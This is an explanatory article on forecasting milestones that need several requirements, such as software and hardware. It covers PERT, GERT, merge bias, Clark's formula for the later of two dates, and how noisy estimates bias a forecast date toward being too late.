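# Technology forecasts that need both software and hardware: when and why the estimated date comes out too late

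## Milestones that need several things at once

Technology forecasters try to predict what inventions will appear, how well they will work and when they will arrive. Forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the U.S. government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. This section covers forecasts of events that depend on several developments that proceed separately.

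A machine that can do a job no machine does today needs adequate software, meaning a program that could do the job if it ran fast enough, and adequate hardware, meaning a computer that runs the program at a tolerable price. A forecaster might study the two separately and reach the same best guess for each, 2040, with a standard deviation (roughly how far off the guess is likely to be) of 8 years. The forecaster would then have to name a date for the machine.

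The *milestone* is the event whose date the forecaster wants, here the first appearance of the machine. The *requirements* are the things needed before the milestone can happen, here the software and the hardware. This structure is called an *AND gate* because every requirement must be in place. The milestone's date is therefore the latest of the requirements' dates. If the software is ready in 2036 and the hardware in 2047, the machine arrives in 2047.

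A *route* is a set of requirements that is enough by itself to reach the milestone. Suppose two laboratories pursue different designs, either of which would produce the whole machine, and one design is ready in 2036 and the other in 2047. The machine arrives in 2036. This is an *OR gate*, where any one route is enough and the milestone's date is the earliest of the routes' dates. For two input dates A and B, an AND gate gives max(A, B) and an OR gate gives min(A, B).

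Real projects mix AND gates and OR gates. *Planning R & D Projects Using GERT* (Enlow and Pritsker, 1969) describes the early microcircuit industry's need for extremely pure silicon crystals. Engineers could look for a substitute material that was already pure enough, refine the crystals after growing them, or improve the growing process so that the crystals needed no refining. Success at any one of these would have met the need, so they form an OR gate. But each option has its own list of things that must all work first, which forms an AND gate inside the OR gate.

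### Dates as probability distributions

"2040, with a standard deviation of 8 years" is shorthand for a *probability distribution*, which spreads the forecaster's belief over all the years in which the requirement might be ready. If the distribution is a bell curve, about 68 percent of the probability lies between 2032 and 2048 and about 95 percent between 2024 and 2056. The bell curve is only a convenient approximation. It places about 5 percent of the probability before the end of 2026, by which time a forecaster would usually know whether the requirement is in place. Removing that 5 percent would move the average date later by about a year, but keeping it makes the arithmetic simpler.

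For gates, the most convenient way to read a distribution is cumulatively, as the chance that the requirement is ready *by* a given year. In the running example, that chance is 16 percent by 2032, 50 percent by 2040 and 84 percent by 2048.

The middle of a distribution can mean its *median*, the year by which the chance reaches one half, or its *mean*, the average of all the possible dates weighted by their probabilities. The two are equal for a bell curve, but a few very late possibilities make the mean later than the median. If a requirement is equally likely to be ready in 2032, 2036, 2040, 2046 or 2066, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2044.

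Research tends to produce lopsided distributions like that one, because a project can overrun by far more than it can finish early. *Project Management Using GERT Analysis* (Taylor and Moore, 1978) describes a computer simulation of an invented but typical research project. Successful runs took 419 days on average, ranging from 277 to 1,514. The median has a further advantage for technologies that might never arrive. Any chance of "never" makes the mean infinite, but the median is finite as long as that chance is below one half.

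Combining two distributions also requires some view of how the dates are related. They are *independent* if learning one would not change the forecaster's odds on the other. If the dates are independent and software and hardware each have an even chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that both are ready by then is ½ × ½, or one quarter. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, a companion to their textbook on scheduling, give the general rule for tasks that run in parallel. For any date, multiplying the tasks' chances of being finished by then gives the chance that all of them are finished. An OR gate uses the same multiplication on the chances of failure. If each of two independent routes has an even chance of being open by 2040, the chance that neither is open is one quarter, so the chance that at least one is open is three quarters.

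The same rule gives the machine's median date. The probability that both requirements are ready is one half when each is ready with probability 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Under its bell curve, each requirement has a 0.71 probability of being ready by about 2044, so the machine's median date is about 2044. If either requirement were enough on its own (an OR gate), the median would be about 2036.

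Software and hardware are unlikely to be fully independent, because a surge of investment in computing would hasten both and a long recession would delay both. If the two always became ready in the same year, the chance of having both by 2040 would go back up to one half, and the second requirement would add no delay. Most pairs fall between this extreme and full independence. According to Baker and Trietsch, researchers in project scheduling glossed over correlation between tasks until recently.

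### A late milestone and a late forecast

The AND gate makes the machine arrive later than a typical requirement does. In the running example, the machine arrives in about 2044, compared with 2040 for software or hardware alone. This later arrival is easy to confuse with a forecast that is too late, but a forecaster who works through the multiplication and estimates 2044 has the right date.

The other claim is about error. Forecasts have a *late bias* if, on average, their dates fall after the true dates, and an *early bias* if they fall before. A single miss is poor evidence of either. If a forecaster announces 2044 and the machine appears in 2039, the forecast was five years late, but a miss of that size is ordinary when each requirement is uncertain by eight years. Bias shows up only in the average over many forecasts made in the same way. Baker and Trietsch distinguish it from imprecision,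 which is how widely the estimates scatter. An expert's estimates can scatter very little and still be consistently off target.

Suppose the true dates for a long series of machines like the one in the example average about 2044. A forecaster who always answers 2040 is biased early by about four years. One who always answers 2044 has almost no bias, though the typical individual miss is still six or seven years. One who always answers 2049 is biased late by about five years. The AND gate is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't determine the direction of the error, which depends on how the forecaster estimated and combined the component dates.

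A machine that needs both software and hardware has to wait for both, but it takes a separate argument to show that people who require both will forecast too late a date. Only a forecast date later than the actual one is an error that forecasting differently can correct.

### PERT, GERT and technology sequence analysis

Engineers were drawing networks of requirements, and arguing about the bias in them, well before anyone applied the idea to AI. The best-known method is PERT, which the U.S. Navy began developing for its Polaris missile program on 27 January 1958 (U.S. Navy, *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1*, 1958). Its aim was to give managers a quantitative picture of progress so far and of the outlook for meeting the program's objectives (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, 1959).

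A PERT planner divides the project into tasks, works out the order in which they must happen, and estimates the time and resources for each. Helgerson (1977), in *Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique (GERT)*, remarks that these steps look straightforward but may be much harder to carry out. The planner gives each task an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration. The usual formula for the expected duration adds the optimistic figure, four times the most likely figure and the pessimistic figure, then divides by six. A research task with estimates of 60, 100 and 120 days has an expected duration of about 97 days. The planner can then calculate an expected date for each event in the project, including its completion, and identify the *critical path*, the chain of tasks that sets the final date. The Critical Path Method (CPM), a similar method from the same years, uses one duration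 per task.

PERT has an AND gate wherever several chains of tasks meet. Its designers added up the expected durations along each chain and treated the longest total as the expected length of the whole project. This shortcut ignores the chance that another chain overruns and finishes last, so the estimated date comes out too early, an error that project schedulers now call merge bias. Baker and Trietsch point out that the 1959 paper itself acknowledged that the shortcut was only a convenient approximation.

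The same paper also recorded practitioners' doubts that experts could give reliable durations for individual tasks. Malcolm and his co-authors recommended a program of calibration, but Baker and Trietsch know of no one who followed the advice. Later researchers gave far more attention to the shortcut than to calibration. Errors in a forecast can come from the task estimates or from how they are combined, so research that concentrates on combining them may leave the larger error uncorrected.

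PERT has a second limitation that matters for technology forecasts. Every task in the network has to be carried out, so a planner can't show two rival designs of which only one needs to succeed. A. Alan B. Pritsker removed this restriction with GERT, the Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique. *GERT* (Pritsker, 1966), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, presented the method, which grew out of a study of the final countdown of an Apollo spacecraft. A planner using GERT chooses a type for each node, the point in the network where branches meet. As Enlow and Pritsker define them, an AND node occurs when the last of its incoming branches is completed, and an INCLUSIVE-OR node occurs when the first is completed. An EXCLUSIVE-OR node is for cases where only one of the incoming branches can occur at a time. A PERT network is the special case in which every node is an AND.

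A GERT planner supplies, for each branch, the probability that the project will take it and a duration, which may be uncertain. Branches can also loop back, so a project can return to an earlier step when a prototype fails. The output is a probability for each possible ending and a distribution of dates for reaching it.

Taylor and Moore, for example, simulated a research project from defining a problem to putting a solution into use, with loops for poor definitions, insufficient research and bad prototypes. The project succeeded in 74.5 percent of 1,000 runs, and a successful run had a 20 percent chance of taking more than 500 days. The other 25.5 percent were abandoned, after 182 days on average. The 419-day average quoted earlier therefore covers only the successful runs. The simulation estimates the chance of success separately from the time to success, so a forecaster who reports only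 one of them has to decide how to account for the other.

Taylor and Moore also note that PERT's results are known to be biased, and they call GERT's simulated results unbiased. They are right about the arithmetic, since a simulation gives the correct average for the durations and probabilities the planner entered. But if those inputs are biased toward a late date, the estimated date will also be too late, and running more simulations will not correct it.

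Technology sequence analysis applies the network idea from project management to forecasting an invention. The Millennium Project's *In Loving Memory of Ted Gordon* credits the method to Theodore Gordon, a futures researcher who co-founded that organization. *A new model for identifying emerging technologies* (Hughes, 2017) explains that the analyst starts with the desired technology and works backwards to whatever must come before it. A panel of experts then judges how likely each step is and how long it will take to become ready for the market, and the analyst revises the later probabilities as earlier steps succeed or fail. Shaping Tomorrow's *Practical Foresight Guide* (2013) describes the method as similar to PERT, but with probabilities on the links instead of durations. The method produces a probable arrival date for the final technology. Hughes found little publicized use of it for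 whole industries or countries, so there is little public record to check its dates against.

Assuming that the list of tasks is correct is less safe when PERT is used for forecasting than when it is used to manage a project. A project manager draws up the list and has some authority over it, but someone forecasting an invention has to guess what belongs on it. The forecaster may include an unnecessary item, or treat a hardware requirement as fixed when better software would have lowered it. The experts' dates for each item are guesses too, often about things that nobody has built.

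In the running example, a forecaster who requires both software and hardware will name a later date than one who considers only one of them, and is right to do so. The remaining question to test is whether that date also tends to be later than the machine's actual arrival, and under what conditions.

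## How the last arrival sets the date

If the software and hardware dates are independent, multiplying their chances year by year gives the machine's whole distribution as well as its median. The running example produces these figures:

| Year | Chance that one requirement is ready | Chance that both are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 16% | 3% |
| 2036 | 31% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 25% |
| 2044 | 69% | 48% |
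| 2048 | 84% | 71% |
| 2052 | 93% | 87% |
| 2056 | 98% | 96% |

Needing both software and hardware makes an early arrival much less likely but hardly changes the late end of the forecast. Each requirement has a 10 percent chance of being ready by about 2030, but the machine doesn't reach 10 percent until 2036. The date for a 90 percent chance moves only from 2050 to 2053. The machine's distribution is therefore narrower than either requirement's, with a standard deviation of 6.6 years and a mean of about 2044.5.

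The 4.5-year delay comes from the gap between the two dates. The later of two dates is their midpoint plus half the gap. For 2036 and 2047, the midpoint is 2041.5 and half the gap is 5.5 years, which gives 2047. Over many such machines, the midpoint averages 2040. The gap between two independent dates, each uncertain by 8 years, averages about 9 years, and half of that is 4.5. So when the mean dates are equal, the delay depends only on how far apart the actual dates tend to fall.

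### Clark's formula

Charles Clark, one of PERT's designers, worked out the general case two years after the PERT paper appeared. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave exact results for two bell-curve variables, which may have different means, different spreads and some correlation. Ross (2003), in *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, restates the formula for the mean. With the correlation written out, it is:

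mean of the later date = m₁ × Φ(α) + m₂ × Φ(−α) + a × φ(α)

where a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) and α = (m₁ − m₂) / a

- m₁ and m₂ are the mean dates of the two requirements, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.
- ρ is the correlation between the dates. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move in lockstep.
- a is the standard deviation of the difference between the two dates.
- α is the difference between the mean dates, measured in units of a.
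- Φ(α) is the chance that requirement 1 arrives last, and Φ(−α) is the chance that requirement 2 does. Φ is the cumulative curve of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- φ(α) is the height of that bell curve at α. It is 0.399 when the mean dates are equal and falls toward zero as they move apart.

The terms containing m₁ and m₂ average the two mean dates, weighting each by that requirement's chance of arriving last. The remaining term, a × φ(α), is needed because the requirement that arrives last usually arrives later than its own mean date. In the running example, a is 11.3 years and α is 0, so the formula gives 2040 + 11.3 × 0.399, or 2044.5.

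Correlation between software and hardware shortens the delay by reducing a. At a correlation of 0.5, a falls to 8 years and the delay to 3.2 years. At 0.9 the delay is 1.4 years, and at 1 it disappears. The delay shrinks slowly at first, and a correlation of 0.5 removes less than a third of it. If a forecaster can't tell whether the correlation is 0 or 0.3, the estimated delay is uncertain by less than a year.

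*JCL in a Nutshell* (Druker 2010), a conference presentation on cost and schedule risk, shows the same pattern with two friends driving separately to dinner. Each drive takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 9 minutes. Bad traffic would slow both drivers, but a breakdown would slow only one, so their times are partly correlated. In the simulation, the later driver took an average of 35 minutes with no correlation, 34 with a correlation of 0.5, and 30 with perfect correlation. Across these three cases, the chance that both arrived within 30 minutes rose from 25 to 33 to 50 percent.

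Perfect correlation removes the delay only if the two dates are also equally uncertain. Suppose the software date has a standard deviation of 12 years and the hardware date one of 4 years, and both depend entirely on the level of investment. The hardware then sets the machine's date in a boom, when the software comes early, and the software sets it in a slump, when the software comes very late. The formula gives a = 8, and the mean delay is still 3.2 years.

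The delay past the later mean date also shrinks as the gap between the two mean dates grows. If the software's mean date is 2035 and the hardware's is 2045, each still uncertain by 8 years, the hardware arrives last about 81 percent of the time. The weighted average of the mean dates is 2043.1 and the remaining term adds 3.1 years, so the machine's mean date is 2046.2, or 1.2 years after the hardware's. With mean dates of 2030 and 2050, the delay is only about two months. A forecaster who is confident that one requirement will arrive last can therefore nearly ignore the other.

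### More than two requirements

The same multiplication works for a longer list of independent requirements. If each has the mean date and standard deviation of the running example, the results are:

| Requirements | Chance that all are ready by 2040 | Mean delay, in standard deviations | Machine's mean date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2040 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.56 | 2044.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.85 | 2046.8 |
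| 5 | 3% | 1.16 | 2049.3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 | 2052.3 |

Each added requirement delays the date by less than the one before. The second adds 4.5 years, while going from five requirements to ten adds only three years in total. But the chance of having everything by 2040 halves with each added requirement. The number of requirements therefore matters much more to a forecaster giving a probability for a fixed year than to one naming a date.

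These delays assume bell curves. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, compared them with simulations of lopsided task durations, in which a task could run late by more than it could finish early. The delay was almost the same for two parallel tasks, at 0.55 standard deviations, and somewhat larger for ten, at 1.65. The exact shape of the curve makes little difference when there are few tasks.

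Clark's formula is exact only for two dates. For three or more, Clark suggested finding the mean and spread of the later of two dates, treating the result as a bell curve, and combining it with the next date. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, tested a similar procedure. With eight tasks meeting at one point, the error in the mean was at most 6.7 percent.

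### Taking the later of two best guesses

A *single-date forecast* replaces each uncertain date with one best guess before combining them. A forecaster who expects both the software and the hardware in 2040 might take the later of the two dates and answer 2040 for the machine. Both guesses are correct on average, but the answer is 4.5 years too early.

The direction of this error doesn't depend on the dates following bell curves or being independent. The machine can't arrive before its software or its hardware, so its mean date is never earlier than the later of their two mean dates. It is strictly later whenever either requirement could turn out to be last. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and Ross uses it as a quick lower limit on the mean of the latest date.

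Suppose a forecaster requires both software and hardware and uses the later of the two best guesses as the date. If those guesses are correct means, the date can be exactly right or too early on average, but it can't be too late. The same holds for medians, because the chance that both requirements are ready by the later median is at most one half.

Adding up costs doesn't cause this problem, which may be one reason people overlook it with dates. Druker imagines a satellite with five components, each expected to cost $80,000. The expected total is $400,000, and the program has an even chance of staying within it, since a cheap component can offset an expensive one. But an early component doesn't offset a late one. If each takes 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and all five are built in parallel, the chance of having them all within 100 days is only 3 percent, and the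 median time to finish them all is 134 days.

### Merge bias in project scheduling

Project schedulers call this error toward early dates merge bias. PERT's designers knew its direction from the start, and Ballesteros-Pérez quotes their 1959 paper as conceding that the estimated times were "always too small". According to the same article, PERT's forecasts were so consistently wrong that the U.S. Air Force commissioned the RAND Corporation to study the method. That work led to MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), which examined the size and direction of the errors.

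Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that PERT's assumptions could put the expected duration off by 33 percent in extreme cases, but that MacCrimmon and Ryavec thought the error would stay below 5 or 10 percent in realistic cases.

Three papers in *Management Science* soon raised more concerns. Hartley and Wortham, in *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966), warned that the usual calculations gave optimistic completion times and identified the wrong critical paths. Sullivan and Hayya cite an example from that paper in which PERT's estimate was too low by 172 percent. This is presumably a percentage of PERT's estimate, since an underestimate can't fall short by more than 100 percent of the true value. The true expected duration would then be about 2.7 times PERT's estimate.

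In *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966), Klingel described a real project in which PERT calculations showed the manager a very good chance of finishing on time when the true chance was very poor. Klingel explained that the error is large when several parallel paths have similar means and large variances. In *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* (1967), Elmaghraby offered two better estimates of the expected duration, but both were still optimistic.

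The size of the bias varies so much because it depends on the conditions Klingel named. For a small example network from an Air Force handbook, Van Slyke found an expected duration of 67, while PERT gave 66. Van Slyke then kept the same optimistic, most likely and pessimistic figures but used task distributions that put more weight on extreme durations. PERT's shortfall grew to 2.7 with triangular distributions and to 5.6 with uniform ones, which make every duration in the range equally likely.

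The running example has equal mean dates and wide uncertainty, so it is close to the worst case for two requirements. Its 4.5-year error is about a third of the wait from 2026 to 2040. Technology forecasters usually have far fewer parallel paths than a construction manager, but they are much less certain about each one.

Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, separates merge bias from another error that makes estimates too early. Hulett's example has three identical chains of five tasks. The planned durations along one chain add up to 17 days. PERT's average durations, which allow for long overruns, add up to 21. A simulation of all three chains gives an average of 24 days. The first 4 days of the difference arise because the planned durations are shorter than the averages, and the other 3 are merge bias. A technology forecaster who enters the most likely year for each requirement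 can make both errors, since the most likely year is often earlier than the mean.

Practitioners were slow to learn about merge bias. Schonberger's *Why Projects Are "Always" Late* (1981) offered it as an explanation for chronic lateness and said, critically, that managers still weren't using what simulation researchers had learned. Goman and Pecerska's *Merge Event Bias in Project Evaluation Techniques* (2020) found that classical PERT was still taught in almost all project management courses and included in scheduling software.

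The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives an example in the section *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* of its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015). Two tests each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36 percent. With a third such test, the chance that all three do is 22 percent. GAO calls this added risk merge bias, and it causes a forecasting error when the planner leaves it out.

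GAO's case study is the Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter. In February 2011, an important delivery milestone for the ship was already five days behind schedule, and 57 tasks led directly into it. Nobody had done a schedule risk analysis, because the contract didn't require one. If each task independently had a 95 percent chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have had about a 5 percent chance of being met on time.

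That calculation overstates the risk if many of the tasks share causes of delay or most have time to spare. In *Path Convergence*, GAO advises schedulers to check the incoming tasks' *float*, which is how far they can slip without delaying the milestone. Ample float makes a merge less worrying, just as a long gap between the mean dates does in Clark's formula.

### Simulation and its inputs

Large networks have too many merging paths for Clark's formula to be practical. Van Slyke proposed *Monte Carlo simulation*, which replaces the formula with random draws. For the machine, a computer draws one date from the software distribution and one from the hardware distribution, then records the later one. It repeats this thousands of times. The average of the recorded dates estimates the machine's mean date, and the share that fall before 2040 estimates the chance of having the machine by then.

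Van Slyke calculated that 10,000 repetitions would usually bring the estimated mean within one-fiftieth of a standard deviation of the correct value, or about seven weeks in the running example. The repetitions also show how often each task lies on the longest path, which Van Slyke called the task's criticality index. In one of Van Slyke's networks, the task most often on the longest path wasn't on PERT's critical path. For the machine, the corresponding figure is each requirement's chance of arriving last. A forecaster who names only the most likely bottleneck leaves out these chances.

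Simulation removes merge bias because it takes the later date in each repetition and then averages the results, whereas a single-date forecast averages each date first and then takes the later one. For that reason, Trietsch and Baker (2011) consider the problem solved in *PERT 21*. The inputs are still a weak point, and Van Slyke said earlier that they were at least as hard to collect for simulation as for PERT.

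Trietsch and Baker used a family of nine completed projects to show how much poor inputs can distort a forecast. For each project, they calculated a distribution for the total time spent on all tasks from the original estimates, as if the tasks had been done one after another, so merging played no part. Eight of the nine projects would still have missed a deadline that was supposed to be 90 percent safe, mainly because the task estimates were consistently optimistic. Assuming that the tasks were independent made the error worse. Even a perfect correction for merge bias would have left the estimated dates for these projects much too early.

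The estimate also depends on how strongly task durations are correlated. Druker says that most schedule analysts ignore correlation, which exaggerates the delay at merges, and recommends assuming 0.3 when there are no data. For the five-component satellite, assuming 0.3 lowers the average duration from about 135 days to 129. GAO notes that analysts often have to rely on expert judgment for these figures, and describes an alternative in which the analyst lists the causes of delay and links each to all the tasks it would affect. In simulation runs where a technology turns out to be immature, for example, design, fabrication and testing all take longer. A technology forecaster could treat a recession or a surge of investment in the same way, without guessing a correlation directly.

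The list of tasks and the links between them also have to be right. In *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis*, GAO says the schedule must include all the work, since any task can become critical. It also says the results show when a program will probably finish if its managers take no further steps to reduce the risks. Managers usually take such steps, so a simulated date can be too late.

GAO's simulation of a veterans' medical center project in Las Vegas may be an example. The schedule had 6,098 activities, and GAO modeled 20 risks using interviews with 14 experts. GAO found almost no chance of meeting the planned completion date of 29 August 2011, and its median estimate was 1 March 2012. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011, three and a half months after the planned date but two and a half months before the median. One building can't show that such simulations are biased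 toward late dates, and GAO had estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of completion by that December date.

For the software and hardware example, simulation and Clark's formula both give 2044.5, assuming 2040 is the correct mean date for each requirement. Neither method accounts for random error in the two 2040 estimates, which can make the forecast too late.

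## How errors in the estimates push the last date late

So far, the true date for each requirement has varied around a mean of 2040. Suppose instead that the true dates are fixed and that the software and the hardware will both be ready in 2040, so the machine will arrive then. The forecaster doesn't know this and has to estimate both dates from trends and expert opinion. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error, called *estimation noise*, with a standard deviation of 8 years.

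If the forecaster takes the later of the two estimates, the forecast averages 2044.5. The machine arrives in 2040, so the forecast is 4.5 years late on average, even though neither estimate is biased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example with two options whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Applied to dates, suppose the software and the hardware will both be ready in 2040, and the estimate for each is either 2032 or 2048. The two estimates can combine in four equally likely ways, and the forecaster gives the later date. That date is 2048 in three of the four cases and 2032 only when both estimates are early. The average forecast is 2044, four years late, because a late error in either estimate makes the forecast late, and an early error in the other doesn't offset it.

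The general case has a short proof, which Ben-Haim gives for values instead of dates. The latest estimate can't be earlier than the estimate for the requirement that will really be last, and that estimate equals the true last date on average. The latest estimate therefore averages at least the true last date, and it averages later than the true last date if any other estimate has a chance of coming out last. The errors don't have to follow bell curves or be independent.

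When the estimates of the software and hardware dates scatter around fixed true dates, the later estimate is too late on average, by Jensen's inequality. The same inequality makes a single-date forecast too early, because there the true dates scatter around guesses that are right on average, and the forecast uses the later guess.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias depends on how much the noise widens the average gap between the two estimates. If the true dates are equal, any difference in the errors creates a gap between the estimates. If the true dates are far apart, the errors narrow the gap about as often as they widen it, and the effects nearly cancel. Clark's formula still applies, with the noise replacing the uncertainty about the dates. The bias is 2.4 years for true dates 5 years apart and about 0.2 years for dates 20 years apart. At 20 years apart, the estimates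 put the wrong requirement last in 4 percent of forecasts.

If the errors follow bell curves of equal width, the bias in the estimated last date is largest when the true dates are all the same. *Estimation of Ordered Parameters* (Dudewicz, 1969) proved this for any number of quantities. Like the delay, this worst-case bias grows with the number of requirements, from 4.5 years for two to 9.3 for five.

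Dudewicz also calculated that keeping the bias steady when going from two quantities to five takes about four times as many observations of each. A forecaster who goes from two requirements to five would have to halve the noise in every estimate, for instance by averaging the opinions of four times as many independent experts. Experts who rely on the same trend line aren't independent, and adding more of them won't remove an error they all share.

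An error shared by the software and hardware estimates does reduce the late bias. Someone who expects too much investment in computing will put both dates too early. In the simplified case, if both estimates always err in the same direction, the forecaster answers 2032 half the time and 2048 half the time, which averages to the correct date, 2040. With bell curves, correlation between the errors reduces the bias as much as correlation between the dates reduced the delay. The forecasts don't become more accurate, since in the fully correlated case every one still misses by 8 years. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions increase the bias. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) cites a general upper bound on the bias, which works out to 8 years for two estimates with 8-year noise.

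One estimate may also be noisier than the other. Suppose the hardware estimate comes from a well-measured trend and has 4 years of noise, while the software estimate has 12. If both true dates are 2040, the bias is 5.0 years, and errors in the software estimate account for about 90 percent of it. Better information about the software would therefore reduce the bias far more than better information about the hardware.

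### Estimating the larger of two means

Statisticians studied the same problem without any reference to dates. In 1968 Saul Blumenthal and Arthur Cohen asked how best to estimate the larger of two normal means, that is, the centers of two bell curves, from noisy measurements of both. They didn't assume that anyone knew which mean was larger. Three of the possible answers are useful for forecasting:

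- The *plain maximum* is the larger of the two measurements. For the machine, it is the later of the two estimated dates.
- *Averaging over the uncertainty* means placing a bell curve around each estimate, as wide as that estimate's noise, and finding the average of the later date. This is the right calculation for someone who thought all dates equally likely before seeing the estimates.
- *Maximum likelihood* means finding the pair of true dates that would make the observed pair of estimates most probable, without assuming which estimate belongs to the later date. Dudewicz worked out the solution. If the two estimates are less than 1.41 standard deviations apart (11.3 years here), the answer is their midpoint. If they are further apart, it is the later estimate, moved somewhat toward the midpoint.

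With 8-year noise, the average errors are:

| Gap between the true dates | Plain maximum | Averaging over the uncertainty | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4.5 years late | 6.4 years late | 2.5 years late |
| 10 years | 1.2 years late | 2.6 years late | 0.5 years early |
| 20 years | 0.2 years late | 0.8 years late | 0.7 years early |

According to Dudewicz, Blumenthal and Cohen found that maximum likelihood has less bias and a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) than the plain maximum when the means are close, but that the plain maximum does better when the gap between them is moderate. The biases in the table fit that finding.

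They found that averaging over the uncertainty has a larger bias than taking the plain maximum, even though it sounds more careful. The estimates are scattered around the true dates, so taking the later one already makes the forecast late. Averaging then scatters possible dates around the estimates by another 8 years and takes the later one again. When both true dates are 2040, the possible dates have a standard deviation of 11.3 years around 2040, and the later of two such dates averages 2046.4.

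A Monte Carlo simulation centered on the forecaster's raw estimates performs this calculation. It removes merge bias if those estimates are the correct means. But if they are noisy, the forecast date is already biased late, and the simulation makes it later.

The effect is larger with more requirements. In *Estimating the Largest Mean of Three Normal Populations*, Sun and Asano (1988) derived the averaging estimate for three means and found a bias of 1.20 standard deviations when all three are equal. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 years, that bias is 9.6 years, compared with 6.8 years for the plain maximum.

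Averaging can still give smaller misses overall than taking the plain maximum. When one mean was two standard deviations above the other two, Sun and Asano found a mean squared error of 0.72 for averaging and 0.84 for the maximum. In the running example, averaging would reduce a typical miss from 7.3 years to 6.8, although forecasts would be 2.3 years late on average instead of 0.7. A forecaster who cares about the size of each miss could reasonably prefer averaging despite its larger bias.

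### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this selection effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, because an overestimate makes an option more likely to be chosen. In a forecast with an AND gate, taking the latest estimate selects for errors toward late dates in the same way, even though nobody chooses which requirement comes last. With an OR gate, taking the earliest estimate selects for errors toward early dates.

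The optimizer's curse concerns the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the option that won. The error in a milestone forecast is the gap between the forecast and the true last date, which may belong to a different requirement. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two kinds of error in a study of experiments that companies run to choose between versions of a product. The two errors differ by the *regret*, the amount lost by choosing an option that isn't the best.

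For dates, regret is the number of years between the true last date and the true date of the requirement that the forecaster named as last. Suppose the software will be ready in 2035 and the hardware in 2045. The later of the two estimates averages 1.2 years after 2045, so the forecast for the technology is 1.2 years late on average. The software estimate is the later one in 19 percent of forecasts, and in those the regret is 10 years, so the average regret is 1.9 years. The optimizer's curse is the average gap between the later estimate and the true date of the requirement it belongs to, which is the sum of these two averages, 3.1 years.

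Figures for the optimizer's curse therefore overstate the late bias in a milestone's date unless the true dates are equal. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a column of results in their original paper after a reader found an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment rose from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.54. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 8 years and the true dates are 2032, 2040 and 2048, the correction raises it from 1.8 years to 4.3.

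The corrected figure is right for the optimizer's curse. But the withdrawn figure is almost exactly the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the *best* option, which is 0.23 by Clark's method. For a machine with those three requirements, the estimated date is about 1.8 years too late on average.

### Five averages in one table

In real forecasts, true dates differ from one technology to the next, and estimates differ from the true dates. To combine both kinds of scatter, suppose that the true software and hardware dates vary independently around 2040 with a standard deviation of 8 years. This distribution is the *prior*, which is what a forecaster should believe before seeing any estimate for the particular case. The forecaster then gets an unbiased estimate of each date with 8 years of noise.

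*Shrinkage* means pulling a noisy estimate toward the prior mean in proportion to its noise. Here the prior and the noise have equal standard deviations, so the estimate should move halfway. An estimate of 2056 becomes 2048, which is the average true date when the estimate is 2056, because estimates that late come more often from late errors than from early ones. The *posterior* is the whole distribution of the true date after combining the prior with the estimate. For an estimate of 2056, it is a bell curve centered on 2048 with a standard deviation of 5.7 years.

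Averaged over many machines, the results are:

| Date | Standard deviation of each date compared | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True last date | 8.0 years | 2044.5 | – |
| Later raw estimate | 11.3 years | 2046.4 | 1.9 years late |
| Simulation around the raw estimates | 13.9 years | 2047.8 | 3.3 years late |
| Later shrunken estimate | 5.7 years | 2043.2 | 1.3 years early |
| Simulation from the correct posterior | 8.0 years | 2044.5 | None |

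Each method takes the later of two dates drawn from a bell curve centered on 2040, so every average in the table is 2040 plus 0.564 times the standard deviation in its row. A method is therefore unbiased if the dates it compares are as spread out as the true dates.

- **The true last date** is the later of two dates with a standard deviation of 8 years, as in the running example.
- **The later raw estimate** includes the variation in the true dates and the noise. The variances add, so the standard deviation is √(8² + 8²), or 11.3 years. That is too wide, and the forecast is late.
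- **Simulation around the raw estimates** adds another 8 years of scatter. The standard deviation becomes √(8² + 8² + 8²), or 13.9 years, and the forecast is later still.
- **The later shrunken estimate** is early because of merge bias. Shrinkage has halved the spread of the estimates to 5.7 years. Each shrunken estimate is a correct mean, but taking the later one ignores the remaining uncertainty about both dates.
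- **Simulation from the correct posterior** restores that uncertainty. The standard deviation is √(5.7² + 5.7²), or 8 years, which matches the true dates.

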